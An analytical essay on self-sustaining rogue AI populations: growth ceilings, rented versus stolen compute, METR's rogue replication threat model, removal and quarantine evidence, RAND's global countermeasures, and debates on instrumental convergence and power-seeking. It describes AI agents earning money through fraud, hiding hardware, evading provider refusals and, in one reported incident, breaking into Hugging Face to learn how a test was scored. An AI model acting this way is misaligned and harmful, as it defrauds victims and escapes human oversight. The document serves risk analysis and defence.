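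Payment services could freeze the money of an agent that rents compute, and hosting companies could close its accounts. Neither step would do much to an agent that steals compute, which loses machines when their owners fix the flaw it exploited, or restart or unplug them. A population that both rented and stole compute would be harder to remove, because it could rely more on one source when the other ran short.

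### Why the curve flattens

A million agents earning $1.10 an hour around the clock would need customers to pay them $9.6 billion a year. Long before their population reached a million, they would probably have taken the easiest jobs and started to undercut each other. Agents that steal machines would face a similar problem once they had taken the least protected ones.

In a simple model of this, the copying rate falls steadily as the population approaches some capacity. The table uses a capacity of 100,000 copies, an initial copying rate of 10 per cent a day, and a removal rate of 5 per cent.

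| Copies running | New copies per day | Net growth per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.9% | 4.9% |
| 25,000 | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| 50,000 | 5% | 0% |
| 75,000 | 2.5% | −2.5% |

The population levels off at 50,000, half of its capacity. In general:

ceiling = capacity × (1 − removal rate / initial copying rate)

If people removed 9 per cent of the AIs each day, the maximum population would fall to 10,000. Removing AIs could therefore keep the population small even if people couldn't remove them fast enough to eliminate it.

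This capacity can change. Manufacturers can reduce the number of vulnerable devices, and NDTV notes that British rules no longer allow default passwords on connected devices. A model that discovers a new security flaw would increase the number again. For agents that support themselves by working, capacity depends on demand for their labour, which is growing. We can easily predict the shape of the growth curve but not the level at which it flattens.

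### METR's analysis of the scale

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which METR published in November 2024, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes found no decisive barrier to a rogue AI population growing to thousands or millions of human-equivalents. One human-equivalent is enough running AI to do the work of one person.

They gave business email compromise as a possible source of income. In this type of fraud, someone poses as a colleague or supplier and persuades a company to send money. Agents that captured 5 per cent of that market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They also estimated that gaming graphics cards made up about a tenth of the compute then available for running AI models, so a population wouldn't depend entirely on data centres. They thought competent agents could hide most of their hardware from the authorities.

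The income would pay for a lot of computing power. If an H100, the usual unit of AI compute, rents for $2 an hour, 10,000 of them cost about $175 million a year. But the calculation assumes that fraud stays as profitable as it was in 2024. Companies would check payments more carefully as their losses rose, and human criminals could use the same AI models to target the same victims. The calculation also assumes that AI agents could run a criminal business and a hidden computing operation about as well as people can.

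"No decisive barrier" is a weaker claim than a forecast of millions. It means the analysis found no single obstacle that would reliably stop the growth, but several partial obstacles could still do so together. The authors disagreed about how likely a rogue population was to reach 10,000 H100 equivalents, which isn't surprising because it depends on how profits, concealment and policing would interact in an economy that doesn't exist yet.

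There are certainly enough chips. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents by January 2026 (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*). Ten thousand would be about 0.07 per cent of that, and the share is probably smaller by now, since Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which it runs for Anthropic, already had about 300,000 H100 equivalents in June 2025, according to Epoch AI's data on the largest data centres.

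Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025. Other owners had over four million H100 equivalents, so a shortage of hardware wouldn't keep a rogue AI population below 10,000. The AIs might, however, be unable to pay for the chips or to keep them.

Household devices are a much less promising route to 10,000 H100s' worth of computing power. A botnet as big as Kimwolf would match only about 40 H100s, so matching 10,000 would take 250 such botnets, or about 500 million devices. The number of copies can therefore be misleading, because a huge number running on television boxes might get less done than a few racks of modern chips. Whether a population with 10,000 H100s would matter strategically is a separate question.

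### Competition from legal agents

Any rogue agent that earns money through legitimate work has to compete with agents that companies run legally. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, says organisations are already deploying agents rapidly for internal work and customer service. If a job pays more than it costs an agent to do, companies have a reason to put more agents on it until the price falls.

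In the rental example, suppose this competition pushes income from $1.10 an hour to $1.03. Customers pay 6 per cent less, but the agent's surplus falls by 70 per cent, and the population takes over three weeks to double instead of one. Hosts could then stop the growth by deleting 3 per cent of copies a day.

The rogue agent is also likely to have higher costs than a company, which can sign contracts and buy compute in bulk. A company can use the best commercial models without worrying that the supplier will cut it off, and customers may prefer to hire one because they can sue it if the work is bad. A rogue agent that uses an open-weight model has no technical advantage, since anyone can run the same model and offer the same service.

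This is a good argument against a large population of rogue agents building websites. It is weaker against a population that commits crimes, because law-abiding companies won't enter those markets and bid down the profits. Human criminals will, but police and banks limit how many stay in business, so margins may remain high. The argument also wouldn't apply to a rogue system more capable than anything its competitors could use, at least until they caught up. Competition therefore limits agents that earn money legally fairly reliably, and pushes the survivors towards theft and fraud.

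### Size makes concealment harder

Epoch puts the power needed by its estimated 15 million H100 equivalents at more than 10 gigawatts. At that rate, 10,000 of them would draw about 7 megawatts, roughly as much as several thousand homes. A load that size in a single building would attract the attention of the electricity company, and probably of others. An AI population could spread across hundreds of small sites, but it would then have to manage hundreds of leases, power bills and network connections.

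Splitting up across many sites protects an AI population only if the sites fail independently. Copies of one model that follow the same instructions would tend to make the same mistakes, and an investigator who learned how one site hid itself might find many others. Human criminal networks have this problem too, though their members differ in how careful they are.

An AI that broke into large data centres would gain better hardware but face more attentive defenders. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute at only 86 sites. Experts consulted by Live Science said that moving hundreds of gigabytes of model weights around a company's network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them, Watkins, considered it infeasible for now for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate itself, because of the resources it needs.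 An agent that rents a server and installs an open-weight model there faces a smaller obstacle, since legitimate customers do the same every day.

The formula treats removal as a fixed percentage, but investigators can handle only so many cases, so the percentage they remove falls as the population grows. Suppose they can delete 500 copies a day. That is half of a population of 1,000 and 10 per cent of a population of 5,000, which is just enough to cancel the growth in the rental example. It is only 1 per cent of a population of 50,000. A team that could easily have eliminated the population in the first month might make little difference a few months later, unless it could automate its work.

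It may be unclear whose job this is. Reid and colleagues point out that when agents operate on the open internet, no central authority governs all participants, and no single organisation that deploys agents can put the necessary controls in place alone. The failures they say to plan for include populations of agents that replicate and take over shared infrastructure.

### What the Mirai clean-up suggests

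The best data on removing unwanted software from household devices come from the Mirai botnet. Anthropic's researchers propose that internet providers look for unusual traffic and quarantine infected homes. They note that this approach cleared 92 per cent of Mirai infections in 14 days, compared with 74 per cent when nobody notified customers.

Those figures come from *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019), which reports an experiment that randomly assigned 123 infected customers of a European internet provider to three groups. The provider quarantined 40 of them, blocking all but 41 approved websites and showing them instructions for cleaning their devices. It emailed another 40 without quarantining them, and told the remaining 43 nothing for two weeks. After 14 days, 77 per cent of infections in the email group were gone, which is statistically indistinguishable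 from the 74 per cent in the group that heard nothing. The emails seem to have achieved very little, and the improvement came from the quarantine and its accompanying notice.

If infections had disappeared at a steady rate, the 92 per cent drop in two weeks with quarantine would mean a removal rate of about 18 per cent a day, and the 74 per cent drop without it would mean just under 10 per cent. Quarantine would shrink any population that takes longer than about four days to double when left alone. Without quarantine, the population would shrink only if it took longer than about seven days to double. Zhou and Freeman's "doubling time of days" could be above or below either threshold.

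The real removal rates were higher at first. Half of the quarantined infections were gone within 26 hours, slightly less time than Anthropic expects even a small model to need to start running on a new host. If providers acted that quickly against an AI replicator, it would lose many machines before it could use them. But the 26 hours don't include the time it took to discover the infections.

Mirai is easier to find and remove than an AI replicator might be. It doesn't survive a restart, so people often removed it by accident when they switched a device off and on, whereas an AI agent could store itself permanently. Mirai also scans the internet for new devices to infect in a way that is easy to detect. Even so, the monitoring service the provider relied on detected only about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers found each day. If quarantine reached only a tenth of infections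 and the rest disappeared at the natural rate, average removal would be about 10.5 per cent a day, only slightly higher than without quarantine.

Reinfection is harder to interpret. When Çetin and colleagues connected vulnerable devices in a laboratory, Mirai reinfected them within minutes. But only 5 per cent of the quarantined customers they followed for five months were reinfected, and the researchers couldn't find a satisfactory explanation. Many customers had misunderstood the problem and run antivirus software on their computers, when the infected device was a different one.

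Providers also have weak incentives to quarantine paying customers, as Çetin and colleagues warn, so the method would be difficult to expand. And it works only where the infected machines are in homes. Consumer broadband networks held more than 87 per cent of Mirai infections, and hosting companies held 0.2 per cent. If an AI population ran on rented servers, the hosting companies would have to quarantine it.

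### Responses that would affect everyone

If ordinary removal failed, governments could consider measures that harmed everyone's computers along with the AI's. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the think tank RAND, examines three such measures that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumes an extreme case, in which a rogue AI has spread or will soon spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. The AI in this case might also survive without human maintainers, which is not a requirement for an AI to be self-sustaining.

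One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The effect on computers is very uncertain because buildings shield what is inside them. Metal siding on a windowless building can cut the field strength tenfold, and large data centres might be especially well protected. But the pulse might badly damage the electricity grid, which would leave people less able to fight any AIs that survived. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

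Shutting down the internet would interfere with copying and coordination. It would also cut off the income of agents that earn money honestly, so a population running on rented servers might run out of money. But the internet can't be turned off from one place. It has more than 1,500 exchange points, over 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many private connections. The United States is best placed to disrupt the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, because nine of that system's 12 main operators have their headquarters there. However, computers keep local copies of these records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and a capable AI might use the numerical addresses directly. A shutdown would also deprive hospitals, banks, power companies and the people trying to find the AI of a network they depend on. Vermeer stresses that even a successful shutdown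 would only contain the AI, and people would still have to eradicate it by other means.

Vermeer's remaining option is to use other software against the rogue AI. Programs that he calls "digital vermin" would spread across computers and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI and so lowering the population's capacity in the growth model. A "hunter/killer" AI would instead find and delete copies, which raises the removal rate. Its operators could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to find machines wherever it could, and Vermeer thinks this advantage might be decisive. But a system independent enough to defeat the rogue AI might itself escape control, and restrictions that kept it safe might make it too weak. He considers such tools more likely to work than the other options, though they remain highly speculative.

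Vermeer concludes that existing global tools are unlikely to be reliable, which makes prevention more important. That is reasonable for the emergency he describes, but it doesn't mean people would be helpless against a smaller population. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as dividing up networks and cutting power to particular data centres, which he says would probably be better where the authorities can identify specific targets. A population on a few thousand rented servers would offer many such targets if someone could find them.

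Identifying the culprit could take time too. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played a US National Security Council committee responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker correctly proved key to shaping the international response. A government that mistakenly blamed a foreign state might lose the cooperation it needed to shut down servers abroad. Vermeer recommends that countries agree on plans in advance, so that they can combine quick local and national responses instead of relying on drastic action by one country.

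## What harm could it do without ending the world?

A self-sustaining AI could do harm ranging from running up strangers' electricity bills to closing banks and hospitals for weeks. Humanity could recover from all of it, in the sense that people could still repair the damage and decide what happens next, even if some victims died or never got their money back.

### Theft and fraud

The weakest candidate for a self-sustaining AI is an agent that copies only its instructions. OpenClaw, an open-source program that became very popular in early 2026, runs agents like this. One OpenClaw agent differs from another by about 50 kilobytes of text files. The rest of the program is free to download, and a language model on a company's servers makes the decisions. *Personality self-replicators* estimates that such an agent could upload its files, including a good deal of history, in about a second over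 a slow home connection. The weights of a large model take up about a million times as much space.

In the post's example, Alice tells her agent to make a copy of itself and goes to bed. The agent uses her account with a hosting company to rent a server, installs OpenClaw there, copies over its files and starts a second agent. This is harmless so far, but suppose Alice loses interest and the two agents start paying their own bills by selling cryptocurrency tokens or running scams. Few people would notice, because from the outside each agent looks like any other web application that calls a language model.

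These agents run on a rented model, so they stop working if the provider recognises and refuses their requests, even if their files are on a thousand servers. An agent might get round this by switching providers or disguising its requests, but in March 2026 only a few companies had models good enough to run an agent for long. Largely for that reason, the researcher who described the threat wrote in a comment under *Personality self-replicators* that the chance of it causing serious harm in 2026 was below 20 per cent, excluding scams that people start. The agents will no longer need a provider once an open-weight model can do the job, which one reader who ran an OpenClaw agent expected within six to nine months.

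At this level, the harm consists of phishing, spam, cryptocurrency scams and stolen computing time. Criminals already do all of this, and agents would do more of it at lower cost. Computing time stolen from household devices is worth little. About 40 H100 chips would match a botnet as big as Kimwolf. At $2 an hour each, they would rent for about $700,000 a year, or 35 cents per infected device. Fraud is a much bigger problem, since one deceived company can lose more than $700,000 in an afternoon.

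### An infestation that never quite ends

People already live with malware that they can't get rid of. On 19 March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers, according to DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026). The operators had rented the devices out to other criminals and launched hundreds of thousands of attacks, using electricity that the devices' owners paid for.

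Police action often brings only temporary relief. In 2021, authorities from eight countries seized the servers behind a malware network called Emotet and arrested some of the people involved. *Personality self-replicators* notes that it was spreading again within a year. Emotet needed criminals to rebuild it, so more arrests might have ended it. Even after police had arrested everyone involved, a self-sustaining AI could rebuild its population from a single surviving copy.

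Anthropic expects something like this to become a lasting feature of the internet. The Indian Express quotes the company's forecast of "a future awash with agents running on all types of hardware", some of them outside human control. Anthropic says this forecast goes beyond its experiments. The forecast also concerns slow replicators, whose numbers quarantine might keep small.

Even a small infestation would be expensive to suppress, because much of the cost doesn't depend on its size. An internet provider that checks every customer's traffic for signs of infection pays about the same whether it finds a thousand infected homes or ten. If it stops checking, the infestation grows back. Similarly, filters have made spam tolerable, but somebody has to keep paying for them.

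### What earlier worms did

The Morris, Mirai and NotPetya worms give a sense of the scale of the harm. The figures for Morris and NotPetya are rough estimates, and the only figure for Mirai is one company's loss.

| Worm | How it got in | Spread | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris (1988) | Flaws in Unix software, weak passwords | About 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet | $100,000 to $10 million |
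| Mirai (2016) | Factory-set passwords | About 600,000 devices at its peak | $2.7 million in lost revenue at Sony |
| NotPetya (2017) | A corrupted update to Ukrainian accounting software | Companies in more than 60 countries | About $10 billion |

The number of infected machines is a poor guide to the cost. NotPetya was so expensive because it destroyed data on computers that businesses needed, including those of the shipping company Maersk, which lost up to $300 million. Mirai took over cameras and routers and used them to flood other people's servers with traffic. Engadget reports that its target was Sony's PlayStation Network, and that other websites went down because it also hit Dyn, which directed visitors to them.

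The Morris worm is the closest parallel to a clumsy self-sustaining AI. The graduate student who wrote it apparently didn't mean to damage anything, but he misjudged how often it should copy itself, and the extra copies slowed computers until they were useless. An AI population could do the same without any hostile aim if its copies took more and more computing power from the machines they shared.

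A capable agent would be harder to stop than any of these worms. Early versions of Mirai tried only 64 combinations of username and password, so changing the password was enough to keep them out. WannaCry, another worm from 2017, relied on a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, so installing the update protected a computer from it. No single update would stop the adaptive worm that Guan and colleagues built at Toronto, so owners would have to fix every flaw it could find.

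It would also be slower and more conspicuous, because a language model is far bigger than any of these worms. Michael Bailey, who helped write the main study of Mirai, doubts that an AI botnet would copy all of itself onto each device. He told Engadget it would probably work more like a dropper, a small program that gets a foothold and then takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. If he is right, defenders could concentrate on the few machines that run the model. He also points out that agents will struggle against well-protected devices, just as human attackers do.

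Unlike NotPetya, which could wreck the computers it reached because it had no further use for them, a self-sustaining AI needs its surroundings to keep working. An agent that rents servers needs functioning banks and hosting companies, and an agent that steals computing time needs the machine to stay switched on. This gives it a reason to avoid a general collapse, but not a very reliable one. Each agent in a large population keeps the whole gain from its own thefts and bears only a tiny part of the damage to the internet. The population might therefore ruin the system it depends on, as human fishing fleets have done with fish stocks, even though every agent would be better off if the system survived.

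### Hospitals, banks and deliveries

The harm becomes more serious when the computers that fail are ones people need to get treatment, money or food. Digital Trends describes a small case from October 2026, in which hackers warmed hundreds of refrigerators in French supermarkets, spoiling the food and causing hundreds of thousands in damage. As far as the report shows, the hackers were people, not a self-replicating AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned in June that the most advanced models could disrupt financial systems and critical infrastructure, according to The Free Press Journal. He was writing about such models in general, including those that criminals direct.

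How much harm a disruption does depends largely on whether it outlasts people's reserves. A hospital can work from paper records for a few days, though more slowly and with more mistakes. A supermarket that can't place orders can still sell what is on its shelves. If the computers come back before the reserves run out, the result is mostly cost and inconvenience. If they don't, people may start dying of hunger or untreated illness.

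An adaptive agent could make outages last longer than earlier worms did. Suppose a company has 1,000 infected computers and its technicians can clean 100 a day. If the worm strikes only once, they finish in ten days. But if agents elsewhere on the network reinfect a fifth of the clean computers every day, the company never gets more than 500 working, because at that point 100 are reinfected each day, as many as the technicians clean. The company would have to disconnect the network during the cleanup, which would also disrupt its work.

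### Could agents take over "the entire internet"?

Amodei gave a much more dramatic warning in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. With the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July in mind, he worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned with human wishes, could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and said the scale would keep growing if AI became more powerful without guardrails. Tom's Guide quotes the passage in *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*.

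The world economy produces well over $100 trillion a year, so damage of $300 billion would be roughly one day's output, or about thirty times the cost of NotPetya. Amodei's figure therefore describes a disaster from which civilisation could recover. His warning bears on extinction only because he claims the damage would continue to increase.

Security experts disagreed about whether AI agents could cause even the recoverable harm. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said that taking over the whole internet is nearly impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, saw "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet", because a swarm of agents needs either a commercial model, which the provider can withdraw, or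 compute that the attackers pay for. A traditional botnet costs little to run once it has infected its devices.

Lee's leash constrains personality self-replicators quite tightly. It constrains an agent less if the agent runs an open-weight model on machines it has broken into, as the Toronto worm did, but it still limits how many agents can run at once and how capable they are.

Agents could also do great damage without controlling most of the internet. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. NotPetya spread from just one provider. Companies also repair flaws through software updates, so if people had reason to fear updates, they would have to choose between leaving a known flaw open and installing something that might be worse.

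If people could no longer trust networked systems, they would face that kind of choice everywhere. A bank that knows one payment instruction in a thousand is forged, but not which one, may have to stop them all. Messages from friends could be just as hard to trust. Researchers at the company Calif used AI models to help build a worm that could take over WeChat accounts and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking a link. Computers and cables would still work, but people would be afraid to use them for anything important. Amodei's literal claim about the entire internet is probably wrong on his timetable, but a loss of trust on this scale requires much less than he described.

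### When would the damage be permanent?

Some people who worry about replicating AI think a digital catastrophe, in which an AI ruins the internet, is far more plausible than extinction. They compare it to a major solar flare, which could also disable banking and communications across much of the world. In their view, such an AI would still have no way to kill off humanity without widespread robotics, and it would have damaged the network it ran on.

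A digital catastrophe seems more likely than extinction, because extinction requires everything that a digital catastrophe requires and several further steps. But a digital catastrophe could still kill a great many people, for example if food deliveries to large cities stopped for weeks. The survivors would still have farms, factories, printed books and engineers, and could build a simpler network or do without one for a time.

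A rogue AI could persist without making the damage permanent, just as people have built cities without ever getting rid of rats. The damage becomes permanent if people lose the means to recover, or if something keeps undoing repairs faster than people can make them. Offline backups and computers that have never been connected to the infected network therefore matter a lot, as do people who know how to run a power station or a hospital by hand. These cost little compared with the losses they would prevent, but companies have little reason to pay for them in an ordinary year.

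An outbreak could also cause irreversible harm outside the network. It might start a war between governments that blamed each other, or help someone obtain a biological weapon. Such an event would still have to be extraordinarily destructive to prevent recovery altogether. The remaining possibility is that the agents improve until they can defeat any attempt to remove them. The early damage would then matter less than the time the agents had gained to improve, and this outcome would no longer fall under harm short of ending the world.

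### Would a clumsy outbreak make people safer?

If the first self-sustaining AIs are incompetent, they might help by showing people the danger while it is still manageable. One reader commenting on *Personality self-replicators* argued that rogue replicators running amok would be very good for humanity's prospects of survival, because everyone could see that AI agents act on their own. He suggested leaving the defences weak at first so that the public would be alarmed. Another reader objected that the warning would lose its force if people learned that someone could have prevented the outbreak and chose not to. This is a good objection, and deliberately leaving people open to fraud would be wrong anyway. But if the defences failed despite an honest effort, the failure would be useful evidence about how well people would cope with something more dangerous.

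History gives some support to both hopes and fears. Within weeks of the Morris worm, the American government funded the first national team for responding to computer emergencies. Mirai exploited default passwords, but Britain's ban on them took effect only in 2024, nearly eight years after the attacks. By then botnets had become a routine problem on the internet, and they appear to remain one, given the three million devices infected in March 2026.

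The response to the Hugging Face attack was much faster. Amodei conceded that the economic damage had been minimal, but within two months he was calling for the industry to slow down. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step of his plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the plan's central measure, which is to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. An incident can therefore prompt a response without hurting many people, at least when it is sudden and investigators can name the company responsible, although the companies may not keep their promises.

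A slow outbreak has neither of these advantages. If the number of rogue agents on household devices rose gradually over two years, there might be no day bad enough to make anyone act, and if the agents used an open-weight model, there might be no company to blame. Anthropic calls slow replicators a "bellwether" for faster and more aggressive ones, according to The Indian Express, but people can get used to slow replicators and ignore the warning. Removing the clumsiest agents might also leave the ones that are best at hiding, while giving the impression that the problem was under control.

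An early outbreak would probably reduce the danger somewhat if it led people to adopt defences that also work against later systems, and increase it if people merely learned to put up with the agents. Securing household devices, keeping offline backups and getting hosting companies to share information about suspicious customers would help against both OpenClaw agents and a later system that carried its own weights. Teaching model providers to recognise OpenClaw agents would stop a good deal of fraud, but would do nothing against the later system.

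## How does it differ from the paperclip maximiser?

The paperclip maximiser is a single, enormously capable machine with one fixed goal. A self-sustaining AI can be mediocre, exist in thousands of copies and aim only to pay for next week's servers. A maximiser would turn against people because they obstruct its goal, while a population of self-sustaining agents might do so because the agents that exploit people spread faster than the ones that don't. This could happen even if no agent started with a goal that required exploiting people.

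### One goal and no limit

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing the goals of a superintelligence. Its top goal turns out to be making paperclips, so it transforms first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. It would also resist any attempt to change that goal. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might well have no rival, in which case nobody could stop it.

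The example is a reply to the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would realise that paperclips don't matter. In Bostrom's view, which he later called the orthogonality thesis, intelligence and goals are independent, so a machine could pursue a pointless goal however intelligent it was. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) notes that making paperclips has little apparent danger or emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, so readers can't blame the outcome on a wicked or grandiose aim.

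Bostrom developed the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where the AI manages a paperclip factory. Asking for a fixed number of paperclips might not limit what the AI does. If told to make exactly a million, it could never be completely certain it had counted correctly, so it might go on building better instruments to check. A machine with no other goal has a reason to take any resources that make success even slightly more likely. People are a problem for such a machine because they might switch it off, and their bodies also contain material it could use.

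### The argument for instrumental convergence

The thought experiment would be a curiosity if it applied only to paperclips. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 generalised it by arguing that agents with very different goals would have the same reasons to stay alive, keep their goals, improve themselves and gather resources. To support a fear of catastrophe, the argument needs four steps:

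1. A highly capable agent could have almost any goal.
2. For most goals, surviving and having more resources would help.
3. Most such agents will therefore try to survive and gather resources.
4. They will do so to such a degree that, if they succeed, people permanently lose power.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom defines the idea as if the third step followed from the second. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The fourth step is an even stronger claim, since hardly any of the many people who want a pay rise want to rule the world.

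The third step can fail for selfish agents too, because gathering resources takes time and effort. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, observes that a billion dollars would help him, but he isn't going to spend his life trying to get it. An AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, since that would delay the milk. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that a state may seek power without wanting to obliterate every competing country, partly because it may care at least a little about the people who live in those countries.

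Even the second step has critics. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that we can't assess this step without an account of what it means to promote a goal, and gives reasons to doubt that existing accounts support the conclusion that the AI would be dangerous.

Most of these objections don't apply to the paperclip maximiser because it has only one goal and can never finish it. It has no scruples that could outweigh the benefit of more resources, and it has unlimited time to use them. The argument therefore works for this imagined agent, but the thought experiment doesn't show whether many real agents would be like it.

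### What if we know nothing about the goal?

Gallow tests the argument by imagining a superintelligence whose desires we know nothing about. He models our ignorance by assigning each possible outcome a random value, independently of the others. The superintelligence is then equally likely to prefer either of two actions, even if one is gathering resources and the other is dancing.

With three or more options, some biases appear. The agent is more likely to choose actions with predictable results, because the average value of an action with many possible outcomes is rarely very high or very low. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the agent chooses three actions with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent instead of a third each. This bias towards predictability has no obvious connection with gathering resources, and improving its own mind might make an agent's future less predictable.

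Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping options open. Suppose the agent sees a different prize on each of five days and can take only one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, it will let the first one go 80 per cent of the time. By the same reasoning, it has some tendency to keep its present desires. Suppose keeping them lets it choose between two outcomes, while changing them commits it to a third. If each of the three is equally likely to be the best, it will keep its desires two times in three.

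These biases are weaker than they sound. An agent that values having more choices might risk being destroyed to get them. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives it the same choice again if it survives. If its desires are chosen at random, it will probably play. Gallow concludes that the thesis of instrumental convergence is mostly false and gives at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

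His result is a good reply to anyone who argues from complete ignorance of an AI's goals. But we know that a self-sustaining AI has to keep obtaining compute, so we can predict that any such system we find will be gathering resources, whatever else it does. For this kind of AI, the third step is close to true by definition, at least for the resources it needs to pay its bills. This doesn't support the fourth step, because a system can pay its bills for years without threatening anyone's power.

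### Theorems about power

Some researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is normal. The best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, relies on counting the ways rewards could be assigned. Suppose an agent can either shut itself down or enter a room and settle in one of two corners. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of them, so the agent shuts down in those two and enters the room in the other four. Turner and colleagues prove a much more general version, in which most ways of rearranging the rewards favour actions that keep more options open. They conjecture that agents would therefore tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

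Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies with an example he calls Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that an agent can never leave. If there are ten of these states and only two corners in the room, the best outcome will be in Dreamland for ten out of twelve agents. The same counting argument would then imply that most AI systems would choose to enter Dreamland. If we think a sensible agent would regard all the sheep as much the same, we are making assumptions about what the agent values rather than relying on the number of states.

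Counting possible rewards also ignores the people who choose them. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Three of these four actions are bad, but we can't infer from this how likely a reasonably decent person is to commit a crime.

An earlier model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, is closer to the paperclip story. They divide the universe into regions, one of which contains humanity, and imagine an agent that can move resources between them. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, it will strip that region of resources whenever this produces a net gain elsewhere. Caring a little may not be enough to prevent this. If the agent would lose at most 10 units of value from anything it did to the human region, but could gain 12 elsewhere by using that region's resources, it won't leave the region alone.

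Thorstad finds the case of an indifferent agent unsurprising, and compares it to his own indifference to the coffee beans he grinds up every morning. He adds that designers could give the human region a large weight, and the agent would then move resources into it. This is a fair criticism of the theorem. But people who worry about AI usually doubt that developers can give a system the values they intend, so the disagreement is about training, which the theorem doesn't address.

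There is some evidence that training can go wrong in this way. When researchers rewarded an agent for having few unwatered tomatoes in view, it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to value the keys too. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts these examples but thinks they depend on very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o, which was far from the best language model available, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

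The reply shows that the model could recognise the objection when someone put it in a single question, but it is weaker evidence of what an agent will do several hundred steps into a difficult task. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face could presumably have explained why breaking into a company's computers is wrong, but they did it anyway, apparently to find out how a test was scored. Using extreme means for such a petty end is a small-scale version of what Bostrom feared. However, the attack had a limited purpose, so it isn't evidence that the agents wanted unlimited resources.

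### Conflict without a fixed goal

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes another way in which AI systems could come to act against people. He argues that evolution doesn't depend on biology and will happen wherever three conditions hold:

- Variation: individuals differ from one another.
- Retention: each new version resembles earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread more than others.

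In his main example, companies use AI agents to compete. A careful company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to make more money, and other companies will copy it. Dishonest agents could become common this way without anyone intending it.

Hendrycks calls such agents selfish, but he means only that their behaviour helps them spread at others' expense. He compares them to male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males. The mothers can then mate again sooner, so the killers leave more offspring, even though they don't act with that aim. An AI agent could likewise deceive its users or make itself hard to switch off without wanting to survive, if agents that behaved this way lasted longer.

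These companies own their agents, so the example doesn't involve a rogue AI. In an uncontrolled population, agents would copy themselves and no manager would choose between them. Whether the three conditions hold there depends on what an agent passes on to its copies.

### Do identical copies evolve?

Copying a model's weights normally produces an exact duplicate, and a computer can easily check the file for errors. If all the copies also have the same instructions and tools, only luck or location determines which ones survive a clean-up. The survivors' copies will therefore be no better at hiding than the ones investigators deleted.

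The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to extend evolution beyond biology, makes this precise. If nothing changes during copying, it reduces to:

change in average trait = covariance of trait and copies left / average copies left

Suppose half of a population steals and half doesn't, and we give thieves a trait value of 1 and honest agents a value of 0. Each thief leaves three copies in the next generation, and each honest agent leaves one. The average number of copies is two, and the covariance between trait value and number of copies is 0.5. Dividing the covariance by the average gives a rise of 0.25 in the average trait value, so thieves now make up three-quarters of the population. If every agent is equally honest, the covariance is zero and the population doesn't become less honest, however many copies people delete.

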